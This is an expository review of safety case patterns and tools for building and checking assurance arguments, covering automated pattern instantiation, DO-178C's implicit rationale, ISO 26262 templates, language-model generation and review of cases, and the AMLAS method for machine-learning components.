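Anyone who wants a computer to fill in patterns must first define exactly what a pattern is and what counts as filling it in, because a program cannot work out what an ambiguous symbol was meant to convey, as an engineer often can. In 2013, Denney and Pai noted in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* that existing tools did little more than copy a pattern's diagram and leave the user to replace each placeholder by hand. They proposed a definition, a data format and an algorithm to automate the work.

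### A pattern that a program can use

Denney and Pai treat an argument as a set of nodes with one-way links between them. Each node has a type, such as goal or strategy, and some text. Most of their rules match core GSN, but a goal cannot link directly to another goal, so the writer must include a strategy whenever they divide a claim.

A pattern has the same nodes and links, plus GSN's placeholders, repetitions, options and choices. Denney and Pai turn each placeholder into a parameter with a type that limits what may fill it. They express repetitions, options and choices as numerical ranges, such as 0 to 1 copies for an optional part.

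Patterns, unlike finished arguments, may contain loops. For example, the York software contribution pattern has a loop that repeats the argument at each design tier. Every loop must have a condition that ends it, or the program filling in the pattern might never finish.

Denney and Pai distinguish data nodes, which contain a parameter, from boilerplate nodes, whose wording is fixed. If a pattern repeats a boilerplate node, a data node must come after it and before any other repeated boilerplate. Without this rule, the program could not determine how many copies to make, and the copies would all be identical.

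Filling in a pattern means replacing parameters with values of the right type, choosing among alternatives, making copies and unrolling loops. Denney and Pai define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all finished arguments that these operations can produce. Tool builders can therefore test a tool's output exactly, by checking whether it belongs to that set.

### Two hazards with two requirements each

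Suppose the engineers responsible for a level crossing use this small pattern:

- Goal: {System} is acceptably safe.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard.
- Goal, one or more: {Hazard} is adequately controlled.
- Strategy: argue over each requirement that controls the hazard.
- Goal, one or more: {Requirement} is met.
- Solution: {Test report}.

They have identified two hazards. H1 is that a train reaches the crossing while the barriers are up. To control it, the barriers must be down ten seconds before a train arrives (R1), and a signal must hold trains until then (R2). H2 is that a barrier comes down on a vehicle. To control it, the lights must flash for five seconds before the barriers move (R3), and a barrier must stop if it touches an obstacle (R4). The engineers enter all this in a table:

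| Join point | System | Hazard | Requirement | Test report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Level crossing | H1, H2 | | |
| Hazard H1 | | | R1, R2 | T1, T2 |
| Hazard H2 | | | R3, R4 | T3, T4 |

The join point tells the program where to attach the row, and it must refer to something in an earlier row. The number of values must also fit the pattern's ranges, and a row cannot skip a level, for instance by supplying a test report without a requirement. The algorithm then works through the rows:

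1. From the first row, it creates the top goal for the level crossing. It adds the strategy about hazards and attaches the claim about H1. It attaches the claim about H2 to the same strategy.
2. From the second row, it finds the claim about H1, adds a strategy about requirements and attaches the claims about R1 and R2. It uses the order of the values to attach T1 to R1 and T2 to R2.
3. From the third row, it does the same under H2, with a new copy of the strategy.

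The finished argument has 14 nodes: one top goal, two claims about hazards, four claims about requirements, three strategies and four references to test reports. Denney and Pai state that the algorithm always produces one of the pattern's allowed arguments if the pattern and table follow the rules, but their 2013 paper doesn't give a proof.

That guarantee covers only the argument's form. If the engineers had overlooked a third hazard, such as a car trapped between the barriers, the program would produce the same 14 nodes. It would also accept the table if someone had swapped T1 and T2, or if T3 recorded a failed test. Type checking would catch a hazard entered in the test report column, but not a swapped or failed test report, because those still have the right type.

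### AdvoCATE and unmanned aircraft

Denney and Pai built the algorithm into AdvoCATE, a toolset they developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to their 2015 NASA report, users can enter values interactively or have the tool fill in a whole pattern from a table. The types can come from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that might distinguish formal from informal requirements.

One of the report's new patterns is for translating an informal requirement into a mathematical formula that a verification tool can check. The pattern's claims that the translation is faithful are optional, so a developer could leave them out and prove the formula without arguing that it means the same as the requirement.

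Denney and Pai explain in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that engineers can also use AdvoCATE to join fragments from patterns with fragments from formal verification tools, writing "glue arguments" by hand where the fragments do not connect. Engineers can also hide detail, search the argument and check its structure. Denney, Pai and their colleagues have used the toolset in real safety projects for unmanned aircraft.

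The main example in Denney and Pai's 2013 paper is a pattern for breaking down requirements, which grew out of their experience with one unmanned aircraft. The pattern's table has seven columns, including each requirement's source, its lower-level requirements and its verification method. Engineers usually record this information already, and a database such as RACK could also supply it, so a tool can build much of the lower part of an argument from existing records. Denney and Pai hypothesize that this would save time and effort.

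### Conditions for a sound argument

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, add a condition that Denney and Pai's definition lacks. They define a template as three parts:

- The parent predicate specifies the kind of claim that the template fits.
- The instantiation function turns the user's data into smaller claims.
- The correctness criterion states when those smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

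One of their templates fits any claim that a property holds for every member of a set *S*. The user divides the set into parts *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, and the instantiation function produces a claim that the property holds for each part. The correctness criterion is that the parts together cover the whole set:

*S* ⊆ *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂ ∪ … ∪ *X*ₙ

Suppose the larger claim is that a train can stop within the required distance from any speed up to 160 km/h. An engineer splits it into two smaller claims, one for speeds from 0 to 80 km/h and one for 90 to 160. Both could be true even if the train cannot stop within that distance from 85 km/h. Denney and Pai's algorithm would accept the two ranges because their number and type are correct. The correctness criterion rejects them because of the gap. It would accept 0 to 100 and 80 to 160, since those ranges still cover every speed.

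Murphy and colleagues call a template valid if its smaller claims imply the larger one whenever the template's criterion holds. Someone has to prove this only once for each template. After that, each user only has to check that the criterion holds and support the smaller claims.

Another of their templates covers model checking, in which software searches a model of a system for violations of a formal specification. It produces three smaller claims: that the specification captures the intended property, that the tool found no violation, and that a clean result from the tool can be trusted. The correctness criterion is that the tool checked the same model that the larger claim is about, so citing results for an old version would fail it.

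Murphy and colleagues assume that someone can always decide whether the criterion holds and whether the evidence is adequate. This is easy for a range of speeds but much harder for the hazards of a level crossing. Nobody has a complete list of those hazards to check the engineers' list against, so the decision would depend on expert judgement.

They mainly aim to write one assurance case for a whole family of products. A product with 20 optional features could have more than a million versions, far too many for separate cases. Their tool labels parts of the argument with the versions they apply to and identifies the parts that may need revision after a change. They demonstrated it on a family of medical devices.

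### Tying each branch to a check

Even when a template is valid, the argument's lowest-level claims must be true. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a program that generates an argument only from checks that another program has carried out. SafeDSE designs embedded computer systems by assigning each function to a processor core and selecting whether to protect it with, for example, a second copy or a separate checker. It searches for the cheapest design that meets the timing and safety requirements.

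A verifier that shares no code with the search program then checks the design again and records each result. Finally, a generator writes a GSN argument in which every branch must end in either a reference to at least one check that the design passed or a claim marked as undeveloped, with a reason. The generator produces no argument if a branch would break this rule, if the design failed verification, or if the generator's catalogue has no entry for a protective arrangement that the design uses.

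For instance, the verifier can check that two copies of a function run on separate circuit cards, which do not share power or a clock, and the generator cites that check. The verifier cannot establish that comparing the copies' outputs would detect the faults that matter, so the generator leaves that claim undeveloped for an engineer. In the arguments that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki generated, 49 to 62 per cent of the branches ended in checks. These figures count all branches equally, but the undeveloped claims include some of the hardest, such as the claim that the development process was good enough.

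In an early version, when a record was missing from the catalogue, the generator produced an argument that passed its own audit but justified a function that had three diverse versions "by development process alone". The generator now stops if a record is missing. The first verifier also took some values from the design it was supposed to check, and accepted designs that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The current verifier recalculates those values.

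By design, the search program and the verifier read the same input, so a mistake in it would lead to errors in both. Every generated argument includes the assumption that this input is correct. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call an argument "well-formed" if its branches follow the rule, but warn that such an argument "may still be inadequate".

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, start from an argument that already exists and automate the evidence beneath it. Their method has four steps:

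1. An engineer rewrites each requirement in a controlled form of English, using a set of sentence templates.
2. A generator turns the sentence into a formal statement.
3. A verification tool checks the statement against a model of the robot's software. FDR suits properties about the order and timing of events, PRISM suits probabilities, and Isabelle can prove that the software never gets stuck.
4. Another program places the result under the matching claim and removes any earlier result.

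The last three steps are automatic, so engineers can rerun them whenever the software model changes. The program also records failed checks, which makes it harder for an outdated success to stay in the safety case. Engineers still have to investigate why a check failed. The checks can be large. One PRISM report covers three settings, each of which has 643,972 possible states and took 40 to 44 seconds to check.

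The manual step deserves the closest review. For example, a robot that wanders around looking for dangerous gas must record an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting it. In the controlled English, this becomes a requirement that an odometer event follows the obstacle event in time. But the odometer gives the distance travelled, which does not fix the location of a robot that has been turning at random. The tool could correctly report success even if the robot did not know where the obstacle was.

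The tools also check only a model of the software, whereas the claim in the safety case is that the requirement "is implemented". A certifier would need a further argument that the code on the robot behaves like the model.

### Language models that write the argument

All these methods need structured input, such as tables or formal models, but many developers keep their evidence in ordinary documents, which language models can read. Early results with these models are now mainly of historical interest. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in patterns. They first rewrote each pattern diagram as a list of logical statements, such as which strategy supports which goal, so that the models could follow its structure.

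Their dataset had six patterns and five assurance cases that experts had written from them. One case was a worked example for the models. The other four covered an underwater vehicle, a pain-relief pump, a messaging server and collision avoidance for drones. The researchers ran each experiment five times because the models' answers varied. They found that the models could produce arguments that followed the patterns, but sometimes misunderstood the relationships specific to a pattern and fell short of human experts. They recommended that people and models share the work.

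Odu's 2024 thesis of the same title lists the measures: exact matches with the experts' text, overlap in wording, similarity of meaning, and human ratings of how reasonable the argument was. The first three measure resemblance to the experts' text, so a sound argument in different words could score badly, and one that wrongly left out "not" could score well. The cases were also small, with 23 to 27 elements each, while Odu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that could exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 documents.

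The drone pattern assumes that developers have identified all relevant threats, so even a model that followed it perfectly would have left that claim unsupported.

More recent work lets the model search for evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) studied a company that had to show that its wildfire detector, a device with sensors and a camera, met the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The model received a legal requirement and a short product description, searched the company's documents repeatedly, and then wrote a case as claims, arguments and evidence. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is small enough to run locally, so the company's documents stayed private.

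It wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of their 356 items of evidence, 307 (86.2 per cent) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues make clear that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They suggest that the other 49 items could help a company find gaps in its documents before an audit. Some of these apparent gaps may be search failures, though, so someone would have to check whether the documents exist.

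The team also trained a smaller language model, BERT, to judge whether one statement in a case supports another. They trained it on the generated cases and tested it on records from an independent auditor. Its best accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a version trained only on the scarce audit records. But the best result comes from 24 pairs of statements, of which the model classified about 21 correctly. If the pairs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69 to 96 per cent.

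The product's owner, a co-author of the paper, served as the human expert and reviewed 60 of the judgements made by BERT and a second model. The owner considered half of BERT's judgements technically correct in one setting, and only 41.7 per cent in the setting that had scored 88 per cent. Ikhwantri and colleagues do not claim that the generated cases would pass a legal audit.

### Language models that review the argument

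In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four finished cases, which had between 24 and 76 elements each. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is expressed fully and clearly, and whether its premises are convincing enough. The researchers tried three kinds of instructions and ran each review five times, which produced 960 reviews.

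A co-author then rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the range of average ratings for informativeness, meaning how concretely a review explained the problems and possible improvements. It also gives the models' own average ratings of the cases, from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors).

| Model | Informativeness, basic instructions | Informativeness, step-by-step instructions | Model's rating of the cases |
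|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.2–3.65 | 1.2–2.05 | 2.6–3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.95–3.6 | 1.2–1.65 | 2.5–3.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.65–3.35 | 1.1–1.4 | 3.05–3.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.85–3.45 | 1.2–1.8 | 2.8–3.65 |

Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative, partly because the instructions told the model to name each problem, describe it and suggest a remedy, which is close to what the rating measured. Even an informative review could be wrong, since all four models sometimes invented things, including elements that were not in the case. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

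The models' average ratings of the cases look similar, but their ratings of individual cases showed little agreement, so a developer who asked a different model could get a different verdict. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the twelve combinations of criteria and instructions, and was below zero in nine of them.

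These four models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. A stronger model would still be limited by the set-up. The models saw the text of each argument but not the test reports and analyses behind it, so they could not have noticed a report that recorded a failure.

Other researchers are trying to evaluate what language models write automatically. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a classifier trained on experts' judgements to score defeaters, which are reasons a model gives for doubting a case. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compiled a dataset of cases written by people and by language models. They illustrate how the two can link claims differently, and use the dataset to train software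 to tell them apart. Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a case could help a reviewer decide where to look, but would not show whether its argument was good.

Some of the problems that language models find can be found without them. In the study by Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified an unsupported claim about preventing overdoses from the pain-relief pump. A simple program could have found that gap by looking for claims with nothing beneath them, as SafeDSE's generator does. Deciding whether the premises are convincing enough is harder, and the models' agreement on that criterion ranged only from −0.15 to 0.15.

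## Patterns compared with guidance documents and prescriptive standards

Many developers can obtain certification without writing a safety argument because their industry has a prescriptive standard. Such a standard sets detailed objectives or techniques but includes few of the reasons for them. A goal-based standard sets broad objectives and requires the developer to argue that the system meets them. Patterns are most obviously useful under goal-based standards, but a developer can also use a pattern to understand a prescriptive standard or to justify departing from it.

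*Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, describes standards and guidelines as essentially specifying only the evidence that a developer must produce. A well-documented pattern should also explain how each piece of evidence, such as a review or test result, supports the claim that the system is safe, so that its user can judge whether different evidence would do.

### The levels and objectives of DO-178C

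Many engineers regard DO-178C, the guidance for civil aircraft software, as the typical prescriptive standard. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart published it in December 2011 to update a 1992 version. Engineers assign software a level in a separate safety assessment, based on the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the software has to meet, and Rushby (2017) gives the totals for Levels A to D. An objective met "with independence" is checked by someone other than the author.

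| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

The developer records the evidence in a set of documents that DO-178C calls data items. In one, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the developer proposes how to comply, and the certifier has to agree to it. Another, the Software Verification Results, contains the outcomes of reviews, analyses and tests. DO-178C also describes activities for meeting the objectives, but it is less prescriptive here than its reputation suggests, because a developer may propose different activities if the certifier approves.

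It gives few reasons, however. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* calls it "mostly rationale-free". A companion document has 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale.

Holloway nevertheless considered the evidence for its success quite strong. Writing in 2013, he noted that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Ground proximity warnings, which depend heavily on software, had also nearly eliminated accidents in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground. In *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby makes the narrower claim that no incidents have been due to flaws in how software implements its requirements. The qualification matters because software can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident. In the 1993 Warsaw accident, the braking software met its detailed requirements.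 In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded as designed to faulty sensor readings.

Rushby adds that nobody really knows why DO-178C works, which makes it hard to predict whether it will keep working as aircraft become more autonomous and share airspace with unmanned vehicles. The standard is also hard to update. The committee behind the 2011 version met for more than six years, with instructions to stay compatible with the 1992 version wherever it could.

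### Explicate '78

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reports the results of a project that NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in September 2012 to write down the argument that DO-178C implies. An earlier project by the MITRE Corporation had turned the document's 1992 version into an assurance case with one claim for each chapter, under a top claim that the developer had taken the document's considerations into account. That kind of argument can show that a developer followed the guidance, but not why following it should make software safe.

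Holloway and Graydon set themselves three rules for reconstructing the document's underlying reasons: keep to its wording wherever possible, don't guess at reasons it did not give, and finish the reconstruction before judging it.

Holloway first sorted the objectives by role. Of the 71 at Level A, 21 seemed to belong in the main argument that the software is correct, 36 in a confidence argument and 14 as context. At Level D the figures were 8, 10 and 8. Test coverage is a typical confidence objective. Software can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements, but there is less reason to believe that it is. In the final reconstruction, everything that Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence, so the developer of Level A software has to justify more confidence in the same conclusion but does not have to show that the software is correct in any new respect.

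### One claim at Level D

The Level D argument has two main branches. In the first, the developer shows that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect the requirements the aircraft's designers gave it. In the second, the developer shows that the finished code meets those high-level requirements. To illustrate the first branch, suppose a Level D program displays the cabin temperature and the designers require the reading to be accurate to within two degrees.

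| Part of the argument | Reconstructed content | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The software does its intended job safely enough for Level D | The temperature display is acceptable |
| Supporting claim | The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements | The software team's requirements preserve the two-degree limit |
| Objective A-3.1 | The high-level requirements comply with the system requirements | Reading the sensor every ten seconds is often enough to stay within two degrees |
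| Objective A-3.2 | They are accurate and consistent | No two requirements set different reading intervals |
| Objective A-3.6 | They are traceable to the system requirements | A record links the reading interval to the two-degree limit |
| Evidence | Software Verification Results | The report of the review that checked all this |

The reconstruction contains a real reason for the step up to the top claim. If the system requirements include everything the software must do to be safe, then software that correctly implements them is safe. This depends on the assumption that the system requirements are valid and sufficient. It also depends on the software team telling the safety engineers about any requirement it adds, because a new requirement could create a new danger.

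Neither DO-178C nor its companion gives such a reason for the step from the three objectives to the supporting claim. Holloway and Graydon could therefore only write that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D, which restates the step without justifying it. The same claim at Level C requires three more objectives: the requirements must be verifiable and follow the project's standards, and the algorithms must be accurate. Level B adds compatibility with the aircraft's own computer. A developer can't learn from the text why the algorithms' accuracy must be checked at Level C but not at Level D.

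The branch about the finished code has the same gap. Its five supporting claims cover compliance with the high-level requirements, robustness, compatibility with the target computer, the separation of programs that share hardware, and the correctness of data files. The text gives a reason for testing on the target computer but does not explain why the five claims together are enough.

### What the project concluded

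These empty reasons partly follow from the rule against guessing. Holloway and Graydon defend the rule by describing how the committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on which objectives belonged at which level. Any guess would therefore have started an argument. Holloway and Graydon conclude that reasons are difficult, and perhaps often impossible, to recover afterwards. That is a good argument for recording them at the time, as a pattern's writer can.

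They also concluded that DO-178C depends heavily on work outside its scope. If the system requirements omit a known hazard, a developer can meet every objective and still implement bad requirements correctly. A developer can also meet every objective for the wrong level if the safety engineers misassign it, and errors are more likely to survive when a Level A program receives only Level D scrutiny. Adopting DO-178C alone would be a poor choice for industries where software developers write their own requirements.

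Another weakness is that DO-178C has no objective that directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete, although it expects the documents at the bottom of every branch to be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. Assessors may differ in how much proof they demand, and Holloway and Graydon suspect that these differences explain some of the variation in the effort developers report.

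None of this shows that the objectives are inadequate. The main arguments seemed generally adequate in the abstract, but judging the arguments beneath them requires details of a real project. Holloway and Graydon think this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. Their reconstruction appears faithful, since the FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions and nobody at two public presentations expressed strong doubts about it.

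Finally, the project found that an approval route based on assurance cases was probably feasible. The FAA had already begun work on an optional alternative, in which developers would show that their product had a small set of "overarching properties".

### Five criteria for comparing the approaches

In 2013, researchers at York used the software of an aircraft wheel braking system to compare prescriptive guidelines with assurance arguments on clarity, rationale, ease of review, predictability and effort. They concluded that the two approaches can complement each other, and that an explicit argument helps to justify the evidence even when a developer follows a prescriptive standard. A single worked example is modest evidence, and two of the four researchers, Kelly and McDermid, had proposed safety case patterns in 1997. The criteria are still useful for weighing other studies' findings.

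The best available testimony on clarity comes from Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* They invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who accepted, including developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from an American federal agency. Seven said that the structure of a safety case helps developers and assessors communicate. Participants in a follow-up survey rated the importance of this benefit at 3.86 out of 5 on average. But they rated the difficulty of navigating a large case as the most important challenge, so some of the clarity is lost as the argument grows.

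The clearest advantage of a good pattern over guidance documents and prescriptive standards is its rationale. Habli and colleagues, in *Software safety*, propose adding an explicit argument about the product, because a good process does not by itself show that the software is safe. A pattern can outline that argument, but whether it also gives reasons depends on the pattern's author. A developer who chose a catalogue entry without a written description would learn little more about the reasons than a reader of DO-178C.

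Stated reasons also make it easier to use new methods. If developers know what a test is meant to establish, they can argue that a mathematical proof establishes it at least as well. Researchers from York and the company QinetiQ developed such arguments for the 1992 version of DO-178, according to Holloway and Graydon, and the group that wrote the later formal methods supplement considered them. Guidance can accommodate new methods too, but more slowly. A supplement on model-based development, which appeared 19 years after the 1992 version, lets developers check some requirements by simulation if they also show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct.

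There may be no guidance for an entirely new kind of product. One researcher told Cheng and colleagues, "You can't regulate something that doesn't exist." Only two of the nine participants raised this benefit, but they had the most experience with safety cases.

The two approaches are more evenly matched on ease of review. One of the federal assessors told Cheng and colleagues that safety cases made discussions with manufacturers less ambiguous and more focused on the actual problem. Other participants worried that the approach is too flexible, because a manufacturer who overlooks or omits something can still produce an argument that looks complete. A reviewer with a fixed list of objectives can at least see which one is missing. A pattern's required claims give the reviewer some of the same help, but only if the reviewer knows which pattern the developer used and what that pattern leaves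 out.

Patterns can also reveal gaps early, as when the Wildcat team found that it had not identified how the software could contribute to a collision. This benefit disappears if developers write the argument after the design is finished. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists after-the-fact assurance, confirmation bias and treating the safety case as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins expects a better process to help more than new notations or tools. DO-178C requires developers to write their plans and agree them with the certifier, whereas a pattern doesn't oblige anyone to start early.

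A large part of the case for guidance is that its objectives have already been agreed. A developer who follows DO-178C knows from the start which objectives apply and which documents to deliver, and does not have to persuade the certifier that the overall approach is sound. The objectives also reflect decades of consensus, even if the people who agreed on them had different reasons. A pattern has no comparable standing, so an assessor may reject the structure of the argument even when the developer has filled in the pattern perfectly. The CLARISSA team has suggested that authorities approve certain arguments in advance, which could make patterns more predictable. Guidance is not perfectly predictable either. Developers notice differences between assessors, and Holloway and Graydon suggest that the lack of stated reasons in guidance may help explain them.

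Effort is the hardest criterion to compare. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues thought that writing a convincing safety case takes special skills and considerable experience, and that a shortage of public examples makes those skills hard to acquire. Meeting a listed objective requires less invention, but a developer following a list may spend money on work that has little to do with any hazard, which concerned the avionics team in the York case studies.

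Habli and colleagues point out in *Safety Cases* that money for a safety case is likely to come out of other safety work. They acknowledge as credible the opposing view that highly prescriptive standards for each industry would be a better use of the money. They found little serious research into whether safety cases are worth their cost.

### Turning a standard into a template

A developer can combine a safety case with prescriptive standards. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* explains that in British nuclear power, where safety cases are compulsory, the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards when a system's reliability depends significantly on software. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case and provides detailed lists of what to consider.

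Another way to combine patterns and standards is to rewrite a standard as a reusable argument. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* (Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues) does this for the main standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The paper's template is a complete assurance case for a family of products, which a manufacturer writes before building any of them. It has optional branches for different products and specifies what evidence the developer will need and how good it must be. The paper's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

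ISO 26262 mostly prescribes a process, so the researchers needed rules for turning steps into claims. They present eight, including these:

- Reverse the order of dependent steps. The standard starts by defining the product and later reaches the functional safety concept, which describes how the design will achieve its safety goals. In the template, the claim about the concept is at the top and the definition of the product is at the bottom.
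- Where one result depends on several others, put them side by side. A hazard's integrity level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it, so the claim that the level is correct has three supporting claims.
- Use the qualities that the standard requires of a document as acceptance criteria for the evidence.
- Where an argument depends on a complete list, such as a list of hazards, add a claim that the developer made every reasonable effort to find more. The support must cover the thoroughness of the search, its results and the expertise of the people who did it.

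The rule about reversing steps applied to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements. It also needs the most care of the rules, because one step can depend on another without following from it. In the example, the claim that the functional safety concept is verified is supported only by the claim that the safety goals are verified. Suppose one goal is that the cruise control never brakes hard on an empty motorway. Engineers need that goal before they can assess the concept, but verifying the goal does not show that the concept achieves it. Someone using the template would have to add support for that claim.

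A template can also lack reasons for its claims because the standard gives none for its requirements. One clause of ISO 26262 lists six things that a product definition should include, such as legal requirements and the consequences of a failure. The template turns them into six claims that the developer has described each item "adequately". This gives the developer a place to put the evidence, but the developer still has to decide what counts as adequate and why these six items are enough. The rule about complete lists affects few requirements, but it is more valuable in this respect because it supplies a claim that the ALARP pattern and the original control system diagram both lack.

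Such a template appeals to developers because it keeps the standard's predictable list of evidence and gives each item a place in an argument. Chowdhury and colleagues had not yet found a requirement of the standard that they could not include. However, they illustrate the rules with extracts and do not report a certifier's view or how much time a manufacturer saved.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

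No published study appears to have directly measured whether developers prefer patterns to guidance documents. Cheng and colleagues come closest among the interview studies, but their ratings concern safety cases in general. Four of the nine participants wanted more knowledge shared through examples, standards, patterns and guidelines, and one of them, a safety analyst, said he had benefited a lot from patterns. The group was small, and recruiting through personal contacts and safety events probably favoured people already interested in the method. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, studied a different question, how practitioners assess a finished case.

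Yamamoto and Matsuno (2013), in *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case*, proposed patterns to reduce the mistakes that Japanese software engineers tended to make when learning to write assurance cases, and evaluated them on a system for managing devices on a local network. Another early Japanese trial, *An Experiment on Dependability Case Development based on Argumentation Patterns* (2013), responded to a complaint that the details of published patterns were not clear enough. Yamamoto (2014), in *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, tried patterns based on diagrams of how data passes through a system on a smart card application.

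These trials test whether patterns help people write an assurance case. That is a reasonable first question, since beginners struggle with the task, but a positive result would not show that patterns help more than a good guidance document, or that the resulting systems are safer. The York case studies by Hawkins and colleagues did not compare patterns with guidance either.

Records of what developers use could indirectly show what they prefer, but Habli and colleagues found very few reports of pattern reuse, particularly between organisations. They attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experiences, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that developers avoid patterns.

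A direct comparison would be expensive. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay for two teams to assure the same product by different methods, and results from one type of product might not apply to another. They recommend observing how engineers work now and testing competing explanations of how safety cases affect that work. For patterns, one explanation is that filling in the blanks makes engineers examine their reasons, and another is that they treat the pattern as a form to complete. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving engineers a pattern with a claim that does not suit their system and recording whether they question the claim or just find a document to cite as evidence for it.

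## Patterns for autonomous systems and machine learning

The York software patterns depend on engineers writing requirements at each tier of a design and checking the program against them. This is much harder for an autonomous system, which makes decisions without direct human control. Such systems often use machine learning, where developers train a model on examples instead of programming its behaviour line by line. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, but nobody can write a complete definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that representative data takes the place of the detailed specification. Data with no pedestrians carrying umbrellas is much like a specification with a missing requirement.

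The car also works in an open environment, so its developers cannot test every situation it might encounter. McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that use Machine Learning*, point out that four pixels with 256 possible values each can form 4.3 billion different images. They suggest testing against the conditions a system could experience, such as glare, rain and sensor noise, which are far fewer but still hard to list completely.

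Performance figures also need careful interpretation. McCloskey and colleagues compare safety-critical systems, which may be required to fail no more than once in 100,000 hours, with a model that is 99 per cent accurate, and conclude that the model's failure rate is at least a thousand times too high. The comparison is rough because one rate is per hour and the other is per decision. A useless system can also have high accuracy. If 10 people out of 1,000 are authorised to enter a building, an entry system that rejects everyone is 99 per cent accurate (the presentation gives 99.9 per cent).

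A safety case for an autonomous system that uses machine learning can go out of date quickly because developers retrain its models and its surroundings change. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still find gaps that engineers must close before these systems can match the integrity of conventional ones.

### AMLAS and the stop sign

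York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) produces a safety case for a single learned component during the component's development. Each of its six stages has a GSN pattern to fill in, and the patterns connect to one another.

| Stage | What it takes in | Main claim in its pattern | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment | The safety requirements for the component |
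| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements and the same descriptions | The model's development satisfies those requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, with results from expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with a log and validation results |
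| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The development of the model is sufficient | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | The model satisfies each requirement | Test results, any formal proofs and a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the target computer's specification and the system and environment descriptions | The component still satisfies its requirements once installed | A log of assumptions, a check of the computer and integration test results |

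Paterson and colleagues follow an invented example through the stages, a camera-based detector that finds stop signs for a driverless car. In stage 1, engineers decide how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They convert this into a limit for each sign and then for each video frame, which leads to three requirements:

- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
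- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1 per cent in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

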